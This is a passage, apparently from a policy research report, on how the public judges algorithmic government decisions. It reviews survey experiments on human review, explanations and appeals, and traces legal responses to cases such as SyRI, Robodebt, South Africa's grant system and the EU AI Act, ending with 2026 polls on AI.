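Researchers would therefore have to follow the claimants themselves. Public records in the United States show whether somebody voted but not for whom, so researchers would have to ask claimants how they voted. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in support for the government from 40% to 35%, they would need answers from about 1,500 claimants in each group, and more if people at the same office tend to vote alike.

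This would still leave out everyone who only hears about the system, and Margalit and Raviv's results suggest that these may be the people whose opinions change. The lottery between offices would produce real mistakes by both algorithms and officials. Before the election, researchers could send a small random sample of other voters an accurate report about one kind of mistake or the other, then ask how they voted. If the report about the algorithm reduced support for the government more than the report about the officials, that would be the first direct evidence that voters punish a government for using an algorithm.

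## Whether human review, explanation and appeal restore legitimacy

A government that fears a backlash can keep its algorithm and add safeguards, such as an official who checks the decisions, a letter that explains them or a way to appeal. How well these work also tests the rival views of why people object. Safeguards should help a good deal if people object to poor or unaccountable decisions, but little if they resent being judged by a machine.

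Human review makes someone answerable for a decision and also puts a person back into it. Support for human review therefore doesn't show whether people objected to the lack of accountability or to a machine deciding. Explanations are a better test because the machine still makes the decision.

### An overseer for potholes and parole

Waldman and Martin, in *Governing algorithmic decisions* (2022), asked Americans on Mechanical Turk how legitimate they found various government decisions. Of these respondents, 294 rated decisions by a computer program and 305 rated the same decisions by officials. Each person read 30 short descriptions, which varied at random in several ways:

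- **Importance:** the decision was about which potholes to fix, which schools to fund, where police patrol, which health services patients receive, or who gets parole.
- **Input data:** the information came from people's online browsing, or the agency had gathered it for the purpose.
- **Errors:** between 10% and 50% of the decisions were wrong.
- **Governance (programs only):** the organisation hired a professional to oversee the decision, notified citizens that a program had made it, or did neither.

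Respondents rated their agreement that the decision was legitimate from −100 to 100. Programs with an overseer averaged 8.9, programs with only a notice to citizens −3.9, and programs with neither −26.4. Respondents seemed to prefer overseen programs to officials, who averaged −8.7, but the comparison is unfair because the descriptions of officials never mentioned an overseer. The −26.4 may also be partly due to wording, because respondents read that the organisation neither told citizens nor oversaw the program, which sounds like concealment.

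Waldman and Martin found that a human overseer helped most with the most important decisions, the reverse of what they had expected. Compared with a notice, an overseer raised the legitimacy rating by 19.0 points for parole, 16.8 for police patrols, 12.7 for health services and 8.7 for school funding. The gain for potholes was 2.3 points, which could be due to chance.

Each additional 10 percentage points of errors lowered ratings by 10.8 points for programs and 14.8 for officials. Having an overseer rather than a notice raised ratings by 11.1 points, about as much as cutting a program's error rate by 10 percentage points. But the descriptions stated the error rate, and it was no lower with an overseer. Respondents may have assumed that the overseer would correct the errors afterwards, or they may have valued a person's involvement regardless of what that person achieved.

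Using browsing data lowered ratings by 8.3 points for programs and 22.8 for officials. People seem to mind more when an official looks through their browsing data than when a program does, and resentment of machines doesn't easily explain that.

### Why notices and impact statements did little for firms

The same researchers studied companies in nine surveys of 384 to 538 people each. In *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (Martin and Waldman, 2022), respondents rated programs that chose adverts, suggested songs, took down videos, hired staff or paid insurance claims. The researchers varied whether the person affected got a good or bad result, and whether the program had relied partly on something irrelevant, such as the day of the week or the person's race.

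The two surveys also compared five safeguards. The table shows how much four of them changed the average rating compared with the fifth, a notice that a program had made the decision. The descriptions mentioned the result in only one of the surveys.

| Safeguard | Result not mentioned | Result mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to a review board | +4.5 | +8.3 |
| Yearly outside audit | −3.0 | +3.0 |
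| Professional overseer | −6.5 | −0.4 |
| Impact assessment | −6.6 | −4.6 |

Every figure except −0.4 is statistically significant. Only the appeal did better than a notice in both surveys, and the impact assessment did worse in both. The notice itself doesn't seem to have helped much. Ratings averaged 25.5 in a survey that mentioned no safeguards and 18.6 in the one that added them, although different people answered each.

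Martin and Waldman suggest that people may not associate the weaker procedures with the guarantee of fairness that an appeal offers. For example, someone whose insurance claim has been rejected can do nothing with an impact assessment that the company did earlier on its own system, but an appeal could get the claim paid.

This fits their finding that appeals mattered only to people who had lost. The option to appeal raised the average rating of bad results from −4.1 to 17.9, while the rating of good results stayed at about 35. The gain was smaller when the program had used race as a factor, with the rating of bad results rising only from −43.6 to −33.2. A right of appeal would probably have improved opinions of a Dutch risk score that used nationality just as little.

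An overseer helped governments but not companies. Researchers at Delft University of Technology found a similar split. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) told 267 people about a bank's refusal of a loan. Having an employee check the cases the program was unsure about made no detectable difference to perceived fairness. The data were about seven times more likely if oversight had no effect than if it had one. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) asked 223 people about a city that uses an algorithm to find illegal holiday rentals. People thought the city more capable and better intentioned when an official worked with the algorithm than when the algorithm decided alone.

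People may expect an official to look after the public and a bank employee to look after the bank, but this is only a guess because the studies differ in other ways too. The loan study had 24 versions, with about 11 people each, and its overseer saw only doubtful cases. Several decisions in the company surveys, such as song suggestions, were also as trivial as decisions about potholes.

### How much of the work the official does

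"Human review" can mean anything from a full second investigation to a click approving the algorithm's decision. *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2023) compared several degrees of human involvement in a study of 1,598 Americans, recruited on Mechanical Turk before ChatGPT was released. Each person read about predicting where violent crime would happen, choosing which pupils a school would admit, and matching refugees with places where they were likely to find work.

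In one version, officials studied each case themselves. In another, an algorithm decided and nobody could overrule it. The other two versions combined them. With high involvement, the official always did a separate analysis as well as reading the algorithm's. With low involvement, the official usually relied on the algorithm and only sometimes analysed a case. Respondents rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7 without learning how any case turned out:

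| Who decides | All three | Policing | School admissions | Refugee matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official alone | 4.89 | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 |
| Algorithm and official, high involvement | 5.20 | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 |
| Algorithm and official, low involvement | 4.84 | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 |
| Algorithm alone | 4.64 | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 |

High involvement scored best in every setting, although in school admissions its lead over officials alone could be due to chance. The differences were small, with a Cohen's d of about 0.2 between high involvement and officials alone, and even the algorithm alone scored above the midpoint of the scale.

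Respondents also rated high human involvement as the most accurate procedure, which explains part of its lead. They rated the algorithm alone about as accurate as officials alone, but less fair. This is good evidence that some people mind being judged by a machine for reasons other than its mistakes. But the fairness gap was only 0.25 points, and it disappeared in policing, perhaps because Americans had recently seen several cases of police brutality.

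High human involvement, the procedure respondents rated fairest, is also the most expensive. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach point out that it saves no labour, because an official still analyses every case. An agency that buys software to cut its staff will be drawn to low involvement, which respondents found about as fair as officials working alone. On this evidence, the agency could let the algorithm do most of the work without losing much public approval.

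### A refusal that comes with a reason

The second Max Planck experiment added reasons to automated decisions without adding human involvement. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024), 4,250 Germans, sampled to match the population by age, gender and education, read three official letters. One refused an asylum seeker's request to move closer to a sister, one refused a mother a daycare place, and one rejected a student's application for a master's degree. Some letters carried an official's signature, and the others stated that the decision was fully automated.

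The letters also differed in the reasons they gave. Some gave none, some said only that the authority had followed the "applicable regulations", which doesn't explain the decision, and some stated the general rule. The most specific letters applied the rule to the case, saying either why the person had been refused (no places at the daycare centres the mother had chosen) or what would have changed the result (choosing centres further away).

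When the letter gave no reasons, respondents rated the automated refusal 0.58 points less fair than the official's on a seven-point scale. When the letter explained the individual case, the gap shrank to about 0.2 points. It almost vanished for the student's application but remained clear for the daycare place.

Specific reasons also mattered more than who decided. Henning and Langenbach's estimated effects together imply that people saw an automated refusal with specific reasons as about 0.6 points fairer than an official's refusal with no explanation (0.82 + 0.39 − 0.58 = 0.63). This is strong evidence that much of the objection to automated decisions is to the lack of explanation.

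The experiment also shows that an agency can make its refusals seem fairer without giving a real reason. The empty sentence about regulations raised the perceived fairness of automated refusals by 0.30 points, compared with 1.22 for a full reason. For refusals by officials, the figures were 0.39 and 0.82, so the gap between empty and full reasons was larger when a machine had decided. Respondents also could not check whether a specific reason was true. An agency could tell someone that tax records showed higher earnings than they had declared, as in Robodebt, and the debt could still be false.

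A truthful explanation can also lower approval. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of the research, describes a study in which people thought a system fairer when explanations revealed an equal division, and less fair when explanations revealed an unequal one. An explanation of England's exam formula would have shown some students that their school's past results had ruled out an A*, which would justifiably have made many of them angrier.

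Explanations and appeals seem to address different complaints. In the Delft loan experiment, explanations made participants think the bank had informed the applicant fairly, and a right to contest the refusal made them think the procedure was fair. Of these two judgments, the one about the procedure better predicted how fair they found the decision overall. Even with an appeal, participants doubted that the applicant had much say. On a scale from −3 to 3, their ratings of the applicant's say rose from −1.84 without an appeal to −0.81 when the applicant could object and send more information.

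### Making people like the algorithm more

*Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) pooled 89 effect sizes from 32 experiments on ways to reduce aversion to algorithms directly. The average effect was 0.23 (Hedges' g, a version of Cohen's d corrected for small samples). That is about as large as the average aversion that Zehnle and colleagues found among consumers, though the two reviews may not cover comparable people or tasks.

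Changing the setting in which people met the algorithm was the most effective approach, with an average effect of 0.55. Capogrosso and colleagues recommend further tests of telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and of presenting the task as more objective.

If aversion were a fixed dislike of machines, these methods shouldn't work so well. But neither method would improve the algorithm or give anyone a way to challenge it. That hardly matters for a person who ignores a good weather forecast, but hearing that other people like the software doesn't help a claimant whose benefits have stopped, and it may discourage a justified complaint. Agencies that look for the largest effect in this literature could end up choosing the safeguard that protects people least.

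### When the reviewer doesn't help

Human review can also reassure the public without improving the decisions. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) summarises research on automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's output despite good reason to doubt it. Reviewers can become complacent and rely too heavily on the machine even when they formally have the last word. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), checking every case also tends to turn into rubber-stamping when there are too many cases. Reviewers can instead monitor the system and step in when something looks wrong, but their vigilance fades over time.

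Reviewers can also misuse an algorithm's advice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an experiment in which seeing a score did not make people's decisions more accurate and, in some conditions, made them more racially unequal. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite bail research by Ben Green and Yiling Chen that shows one way the disparity can widen. People were more likely to depart from the algorithm's recommendation in ways that disadvantaged Black defendants and favored white ones.

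Not all reviewers defer to algorithms. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found that Dutch civil servants studied after the benefits scandal rarely followed a score that contradicted a written evaluation. Training and better information may also help. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that explanations about fairness led people to make fairer parole decisions with AI in laboratory tasks. But independence isn't enough, because a reviewer who disagrees with the algorithm may be wrong.

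Suppose a program decides 1,000 claims and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer who checks them all catches 30 of the mistakes, but also overturns 5% of the 900 correct decisions, or 45. There are now 70 + 45 = 115 wrong decisions, more than before the review. In general, review reduces errors only if:

error rate × share of wrong decisions overturned > (1 − error rate) × share of correct decisions overturned

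The more accurate a program is, the harder it is for someone who checks every case to improve on it. If the program gets 10% of decisions wrong, the reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a correct one to reduce the total number of errors. At an error rate of 2%, the reviewer must be more than 49 times as likely.

Appeals are easier to get right because the people affected help choose which cases are reviewed. If half of appealed decisions are wrong, a reviewer reduces errors by being more likely to overturn a wrong decision than a correct one. Appellants can also supply evidence the program never had, such as a payslip. But appeals only help people who appeal, and most people with false Robodebts never did.

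### Acceptance and whether a safeguard deserves it

Survey experiments can measure perceived legitimacy, meaning whether people think better of a decision when they hear about a safeguard. They cannot measure normative legitimacy, which depends on whether the safeguard prevents or corrects wrong decisions, or gives people a real chance to have them changed. Waldman and Martin themselves warn against treating popular approval as the only test of a safeguard, and note reasons to think that a human overseer is not enough.

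Employees of the Dutch tax authority checked flagged applications by hand. A survey respondent who read this in 2013 would probably have found it reassuring, but the checks did not protect the families involved.

An agency can test its reviewers by mixing cases with known errors into their work, as airports do when they project images of weapons into luggage scans. It could publish how many of these errors the reviewers catch, but it would also have to publish how often they overturn correct decisions, since a reviewer who rejects every decision would catch every error.

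Agencies also have a selfish reason to make review and appeal work. In the UK experiment on tax, welfare and bail, people who read about faults in review and appeal trusted the government much less than those who read only about the benefits of AI. Approval won by an empty safeguard may therefore last only until journalists expose it.

*Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025), another Delft study, reports that people affected by algorithmic decisions wanted help understanding a decision, support in challenging it, and clarity about who was responsible. Yurrita (2023) argued in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making* that researchers should judge explanations by how well they serve people's right to contest. By that standard, an explanation has to cover why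 an agency built the system and chose to use it, as well as how it reached one result. A mother refused a daycare place can't do much if she is told only that her chosen centres are full, but she could challenge a rule that ranked her application below others.

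## How disputes over algorithmic decisions have changed the law

Public anger can produce a new law, or it can push people to use a law that already exists. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) expects the first, arguing that AI systems that work well but that the public sees as illegitimate invite resistance and a regulatory backlash, as social media platforms did. Comparing dates is a first check on this idea, because anger can't have caused a rule that lawmakers had already written. But a law passed after a scandal may have been in preparation for years, so a document in which lawmakers or judges name the scandal is better evidence.

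### A fraud detector that the judges could not inspect

The Dutch government's System Risk Indication, or SyRI, let public authorities pool up to 17 categories of data about residents, and a model then picked out people who might be committing benefit, tax or labour fraud. It was separate from the risk score in the childcare benefits scandal. Parliament passed the SyRI law in 2014 without meaningful debate, according to OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states*. Authorities used the system only in what they called problem neighbourhoods, and they did not have to tell people that it had flagged them.

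On 5 February 2020 The Hague District Court ruled that the SyRI law had no binding effect because it breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020). The judges accepted that the state could fight fraud, but found the use of SyRI "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" to justify the intrusion. The government had not disclosed the risk model or the indicators it used, even to the court.

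Article 8 dates from 1950, so in this case the rule existed before the dispute, and the anger came after the lawsuit had begun. Privacy groups and two well-known individuals sued in early 2018. The country's largest trade union joined late that year and campaigned in two poor parts of Rotterdam, which led to a surge of press coverage in the summer of 2019. That October the United Nations' expert on extreme poverty sent the court a brief about the targeting of poor neighbourhoods, and the judges referred to it in their ruling.

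The campaign therefore helped shape the arguments, but we can't tell whether it changed the result. The complaint about secrecy, which mattered most to the judges, fits the original privacy case as well as it fits the campaign. This account also comes from the founder of a university project that helped prepare the UN brief, who had reason to value the campaign highly.

The government did not appeal, but it did not give up pooling data. A new law that took effect on 1 March 2025 sets strict conditions for four existing partnerships that work against organised crime and money laundering, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024). The trade magazine Computable reports that people are notified when the partners exchange their data, which SyRI never offered. The union opposed this law too, as did the groups that had sued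 over SyRI, but the Senate passed it. The groups had warned senators that the partners could share suspicions and blacklists as well as facts, and the SyRI coalition's *Brief SyRI coalitie inzake voorstel Wet Gegevensverwerking door Samenwerkingsverbanden* (2024) cited the benefits scandal as proof that such risks are real.

### South Africa's online-only grant

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for adults with too little money to support themselves. It now pays R370 a month, about US$23. In April 2022, new regulations required people to apply online, cut the income limit from R595 to R350 a month, and gave bank records priority over government databases when they disagreed. Between March and April 2022, applications fell from over 15.8 million to 8.1 million and approvals from 10.9 million to 5.6 million, according to Twala's (2025) judgment in *Institute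 for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*. The lower income limit must explain some of the fall, so these figures don't show how many people the automated checks turned away.

The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and #PayTheGrants, which organises working-class communities, challenged the system in court. By then the income limit had risen to R624. The bank check counted any deposit as income, so someone whose sister sent R700 for a child's school uniform would have exceeded the limit and lost that month's grant. Both sides accepted that the government's databases were out of date. The government also conceded that the appeal process was too narrow because applicants could not offer new evidence.

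On 23 January 2025 Twala ruled that the online-only rule and both checks were unreasonable and unfair, and that the "fully automated" bank check breached the constitutional rights to equality and social security. The government had estimated that more than 18.3 million people had too little to live on but budgeted for 10.5 million, and Twala concluded that it used the checks to keep down the number of recipients. Roberts (2026) summarises the ruling as finding that the system's design unlawfully excluded millions of eligible people.

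Twala gave the government leave to appeal in March 2025, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* reports that the Treasury put the cost of expanding the grant at up to R139 billion a year. The social security agency's lawyer said that replacing automation with human decisions for about 15 million people would cause "administrative paralysis". The judges asked why people who could not afford a phone couldn't get help at the agency's offices. They have not yet ruled. Damons (2026), in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*, reports that the social development department told parliament on 25 November that it could not finalise its planned basic income policy until the court ruled.

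The case is linked to public anger through the movement that brought it, whose name is a demand for money. At the appeal, the movement's lawyer argued that a government wanting fewer recipients should openly change the criteria instead of relying on barriers and faulty databases. That objection would apply equally if human clerks were told to obstruct applications. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley argues in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that automated decisions aren't inherently unlawful, but somebody has to check that they meet constitutional requirements. His organisation has joined the appeal as a friend of the court, an outsider that advises the judges, to explain how algorithms can harm the right to social security (Wits University's *Human rights implications of using algorithms for social grants* (2026)).

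### What Australia enacted after Robodebt

The royal commission on Robodebt recommended a consistent legal framework for automation, with notices in plain language, a clear route to review and published rules that experts could check. It also recommended a body with the power to audit automated systems. In November 2023 the government accepted almost all of the commission's recommendations, at least in principle. It consulted the public on the legal framework from November 2024 to January 2025, but more than three years after the commission reported, the framework is still a proposal.

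Australia moved faster on its tribunals. During Robodebt, the government could ignore tribunal rulings because nobody published them. In October 2024 a new Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old one, and it must publish decisions that settle an important legal point or have important implications for government policy. Parliament also revived an expert council that oversees the review system, as the commission had asked. But the scandal only added to a reform that was already under way. The government had announced in December 2022, seven months before the commission reported, that it would abolish the old tribunal, mainly because earlier ministers had filled it with political allies.

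The new disclosure rule has a weaker link to Robodebt. From 10 December 2026, government agencies and larger companies must state in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information they use in automated decisions that could significantly affect people. The rule came out of a review of privacy law that began in 2020, after an inquiry into digital platforms such as Google and Facebook. A welfare recipient would learn from the privacy policy that a computer uses their earnings data, but not how it calculated a particular debt.

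In late 2025, by contrast, parliament retrospectively legalised a method that officials had often used before December 2020 to spread wages across benefit fortnights. The method was older than Robodebt and differed from its averaging, but it also made debts unreliable. Parliament also set up a scheme of small payments for people it had affected. The Robodebt scandal had led politicians to apologise for one unlawful calculation, but they were not willing to reopen every other debt.

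### Registers of algorithms

An algorithm register is a public list of the algorithms a government uses. It helps people find out that an algorithm exists, which is the first step towards a backlash. The Dutch register has the best documented link to a scandal of any rule in this section. In January 2021, days after the government resigned, parliament debated the childcare benefits report, and the opposition politician Jesse Klaver proposed a motion asking for a register. The Dutch government (2025) told parliament that it had launched the register in 2022 partly because of that motion.

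Dutch officials were slow to fill the algorithm register. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) found that 70 government organisations had used or tested 433 AI systems but had published only 5% of them, or about 22, in the register. Dutch News' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) reported this finding and noted that the register grew out of the benefits scandal. The register also covers simpler algorithms, and it grew from 675 entries at the start of 2025 to 1,000 that September.

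In January 2025, the Dutch parliament asked whether registering algorithms should become a legal duty. A ministry memo from the Dutch government advised that June that a law would slow things down, take a lot of time and money, and need expensive supervision. The minister chose "obligatory self-regulation" instead. The finance ministry planned to list the tax authority's algorithms in 2025, but those of the benefits service, which now handles the payments at the centre of the scandal, would follow only in 2026, according to the Dutch government. The justice and asylum ministries gave increasing citizens' trust as a reason for publishing (Dutch government). According to *Netherlands* (2026), a law journal article, no Dutch national act defines an automated administrative decision.

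The British government's data ethics centre began reviewing bias in algorithms in 2018, before the exam grading scandal of August 2020, and recommended compulsory transparency that November. The government introduced a reporting standard in 2021 and made it compulsory for its departments in February 2024. In November 2024 the Guardian found that no Whitehall department had registered a system since the standard became compulsory. The bad publicity got officials to comply, and a batch of new records appeared within weeks.

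Canada released its first federal AI register in November 2025, though no scandal had prompted it. The government said it used AI to be more efficient and hoped the register would reduce duplication between departments. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono et al., 2026) analysed all 409 entries, which came from 42 of the government's more than 200 departments and agencies. About 86% of the systems were for government employees, and 21.4% used personal information. Another 24.4% had entries that didn't list the data used.

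The researchers found that few entries explained how staff were trained to interpret a system's output or spot its mistakes, and many never mentioned that it could be wrong. One tool at the border agency draws on 28 banks of personal data to flag high-risk travellers and goods. Its entry includes almost nothing about how officers review those flags, so a traveller who keeps getting stopped could learn that the tool exists but not whether anyone had checked the flag. Completed impact assessments were also rare, although federal rules have required them for automated decisions since 2019. Das and colleagues cite a separate count in which only 4% of 303 automated tools had a published government assessment.

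The register does not mention Chinook, the visa tool that immigration lawyers have criticised, by name. Officials may have listed it under another name, or decided that a tool built on Excel isn't AI. Das and colleagues studied only the text of the register, so they can't say how carefully officers work in practice.

### Cities that banned facial recognition, and changed their minds

In May 2019 San Francisco became the first American city to ban its own agencies from using facial recognition. Its police weren't using it at the time, so lawmakers were responding to warnings about the technology, not to a local scandal.

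The link to public anger is clearer in 2020. Boston's council voted to ban the city's use of facial recognition on 24 June, a month after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd and protests spread across the country. The same day, the New York Times reported that Detroit police had wrongly arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, after software matched an old photo of him to footage of a shoplifter. The protests were about police violence and racism, and facial recognition was one of several police tools that lost support. Detroit never banned it, but in a 2024 settlement with Williams, the city agreed that its police would not arrest anyone based on a match alone.

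Some bans on police use of facial recognition did not last. New Orleans passed one in December 2020, then voted 4–2 in July 2022 to let police use the technology for violent crimes, after a steep rise in killings. In 2021 Virginia barred local police from using it without specific approval from the legislature. The legislature gave that approval the next year, on condition that the software passed an accuracy test. The timing suggests that fear of crime had overtaken anger at the police, although two reversals are too few to show a pattern. Boston and San Francisco have kept their bans.

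Police also found ways around the rules on facial recognition. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin, where it was banned, had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. In 2025 it reported that New Orleans police had received live alerts from a private camera network for two years, which the city's looser 2022 rules did not permit. Public anger therefore changed police practice less than the bans suggest.

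### A French outcry and the GDPR

The European Union's main rule on automated decisions is older than any of the scandals. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply where a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

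The wording of Article 22 descends from a 1995 EU directive, which in turn drew on a French law of January 1978 that barred courts from judging a person's conduct on the basis of an automated profile. The French law followed a public outcry over a plan, called SAFARI, to link government files through each citizen's identification number, which *Le Monde* revealed in March 1974. The government responded by setting up a commission, whose work led to the law. People were angry about the state collecting files on them, rather than about algorithmic decisions, and the commission went on to consider what computers might do with those files.

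Article 22 did little to prevent the later scandals. When English students complained in August 2020, the data protection regulator noted Ofqual's position that its decisions were not automated because teachers and exam board staff took part. Street protests forced the government to drop the exam formula within days, when the legal argument about it had barely begun. Dutch tax employees checked flagged families by hand, so the tax authority could have made the same argument as Ofqual. In the SyRI case, the judges left open whether Article 22 applied and relied on the right to private life.

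In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a German woman who was refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. It held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The woman brought the case without a public movement behind her. Britain, by contrast, has loosened its rules. Since February 2026, organisations there have been able to make significant automated decisions on wider grounds, provided they tell people and let them contest the result. A tighter rule applies to sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. Parliament made the change less than five years after students protested against an algorithm outside the education department.

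### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is the closest Europe has come to a general law on the systems that caused the scandals. It classes AI systems as high-risk when they are used, for example, to grade students, select job applicants, assess claims for public benefits or predict crime. Their providers must manage risks, check data quality, keep records and make human oversight possible. Public bodies must assess the effect on fundamental rights before using a system, and people can ask for an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them.

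The European Commission was already working on AI rules when the Dutch government resigned over the benefits scandal in January 2021. It had appointed an expert group in 2018 and set out the idea of high-risk AI in a February 2020 paper, and it proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The scandal had more influence on what legislators added. In October 2021 Amnesty International published a report on the scandal that called for compulsory human rights assessments. The European Parliament took up the scandal and its algorithms in 2022, and its 2023 version of the Act included a duty to assess effects on fundamental rights, which the Commission's draft had lacked. Campaigners had wanted such assessments earlier, but the Dutch case gave them an example from inside the EU.

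Legislators agreed in May 2026 to postpone the high-risk duties, partly because the technical standards that companies need weren't ready. The timetable is now:

- **2 February 2025:** bans on a few practices, including some kinds of social scoring.
- **2 August 2025:** duties for companies that make general-purpose AI models.
- **2 December 2027:** high-risk duties for uses such as grading, hiring, benefits and policing, originally due on 2 August 2026.
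- **2 August 2028:** high-risk duties for AI built into products that already need safety approval, originally due a year earlier.

The duties that the scandals helped to strengthen will apply almost seven years after the Dutch government fell. Even then, they may not cover some of the systems that angered people most. The EU's AI Act covers systems that infer how to produce an output, and its preamble excludes those that only follow rules written entirely by people. Robodebt would probably be excluded because it simply divided a year's income by 26, as would a check like South Africa's on whether deposits exceed R624. England's exam formula is a borderline case, since it used past results to predict grades.

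### State laws in America

American states began writing broader laws on automated decisions before any single scandal prompted them to. Colorado passed the first in May 2024, requiring companies to guard against discrimination by AI in areas such as hiring, loans and housing. Its sponsors had worked with legislators from other states on a common model, and Governor Jared Polis expressed reservations publicly when he signed it. Technology companies and local businesses opposed the law more loudly than the public had ever called for it. The state delayed the law from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one that relies mainly on notices, explanations and human review and is due to take effect in January 2027.

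California's rules have a better claim to popular support because they come from a privacy measure that 56% of voters approved in November 2020. The measure told a new agency to regulate automated decisions, but it was mostly about the sale of personal data, and few voters can have chosen it for that one clause. From January 2027, the agency's rules require businesses that use automated systems for significant decisions to tell people beforehand and, in many cases, to let them opt out. The agency cut back its draft after businesses complained about the cost.

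The clearest link between public anger and a state law is in health insurance. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna were using software to reject claims in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Families then sued UnitedHealth, the largest insurer, alleging that an algorithm had cut off elderly patients' care. In September 2024 California passed a law that allows only licensed health professionals to refuse care as medically unnecessary. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas followed with their own laws in 2025.

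These laws treat refusals and approvals differently. Texas, for example, bars insurers from letting an automated system refuse care but allows them to use one to approve it. That matches Raviv's finding that people accept algorithms more readily for helping than for punishing. But Americans resented insurers' refusals long before anyone automated them, so regulating the software may have been a way for legislators to act on an old grievance.

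### Systems that agencies drop or hide

Fear of criticism can also lead agencies to give up tools that were doing some good. The best evidence that this matters comes from child protection. Oregon had a tool for predicting maltreatment and decided to drop it within weeks of an Associated Press report on racial disparities in a similar one in Pennsylvania. Yet the economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills ran a randomised trial of such a tool in another American county and found that fewer children ended up in hospital with injuries when staff could see the scores. Oregon's own tool may have been useless or harmful, but the state decided to drop it without running such a trial.

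Agencies can also exaggerate what they lose to a ban. Police in New Orleans said they needed facial recognition to solve violent crimes, but Politico found that the searches they made in roughly the first year after the city's ban ended led to one arrest.

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to publish a yearly bias audit of software that largely decides whom they hire, but the law leaves room for concealment. Researchers who checked 391 employers found 18 published audits. Employers judge for themselves whether their software plays a large enough part to count, so one that has a person glance at the rankings can decide that the law doesn't apply. They also have a reason not to publish, because an audit invites criticism and withholding one carries little risk.

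The Netherlands Court of Audit concluded that public organisations, too, have an incentive to classify their AI systems as low-risk, since a higher risk class brings more duties. More than half of the systems it counted had no assessment of risks against benefits. A welfare office could therefore respond to the benefits scandal by describing its fraud score as a simple aid to staff, and claimants would be less likely to learn about the score than before.

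## How distrust of AI decisions could steer AI governance

English students, Dutch parents and Australian welfare recipients each fought a single system. In 2026 AI as a whole became a political issue in the United States, where candidates campaigned on it and pollsters asked about it every few weeks. Distrust that once ended the use of a single fraud score could now shape the rules for systems nobody has complained about. But most of the polling is about AI in general, and respondents may be thinking of chatbots, lost jobs or electricity bills rather than decisions about people.

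### What pollsters asked in 2026

The AP-NORC Center, a polling organisation run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 American adults on 24–28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. People might want human control because they fear a rogue superintelligence or because an algorithm refused them a mortgage, and the poll results don't distinguish between these reasons.

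In the same month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. The question is easy to agree with, since a person who puts the risk at 1% could reasonably be somewhat concerned. 52% were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more worried about autonomous AI agents.

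Max Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that asked for an overall view of AI in different ways, because wording matters so much. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones in every survey. All five drew random samples, of between 1,320 and 3,488 adults. When Pew asked how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made people feel, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited and 37% were equally both. Quinnipiac's March poll offered no middle answer, and 55% said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, while 34% said it would do more good than harm.

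Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*), so an American backlash may not spread very far to other countries.

### Decisions, jobs, data centres and survival

The most useful poll for separating these worries is Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for which interviewers phoned 1,397 adults on 19–23 March. It asked about specific uses of AI as well as about AI in general:

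| Worry | What Quinnipiac asked about | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Having an AI program as your direct supervisor | 80% unwilling, 15% willing |
| Decisions | The military using AI to select targets | 51% oppose, 36% support |
| Decisions | Reading medical scans, if AI were proven more accurate | 81% want AI and a human, 14% a human alone, 3% AI alone |
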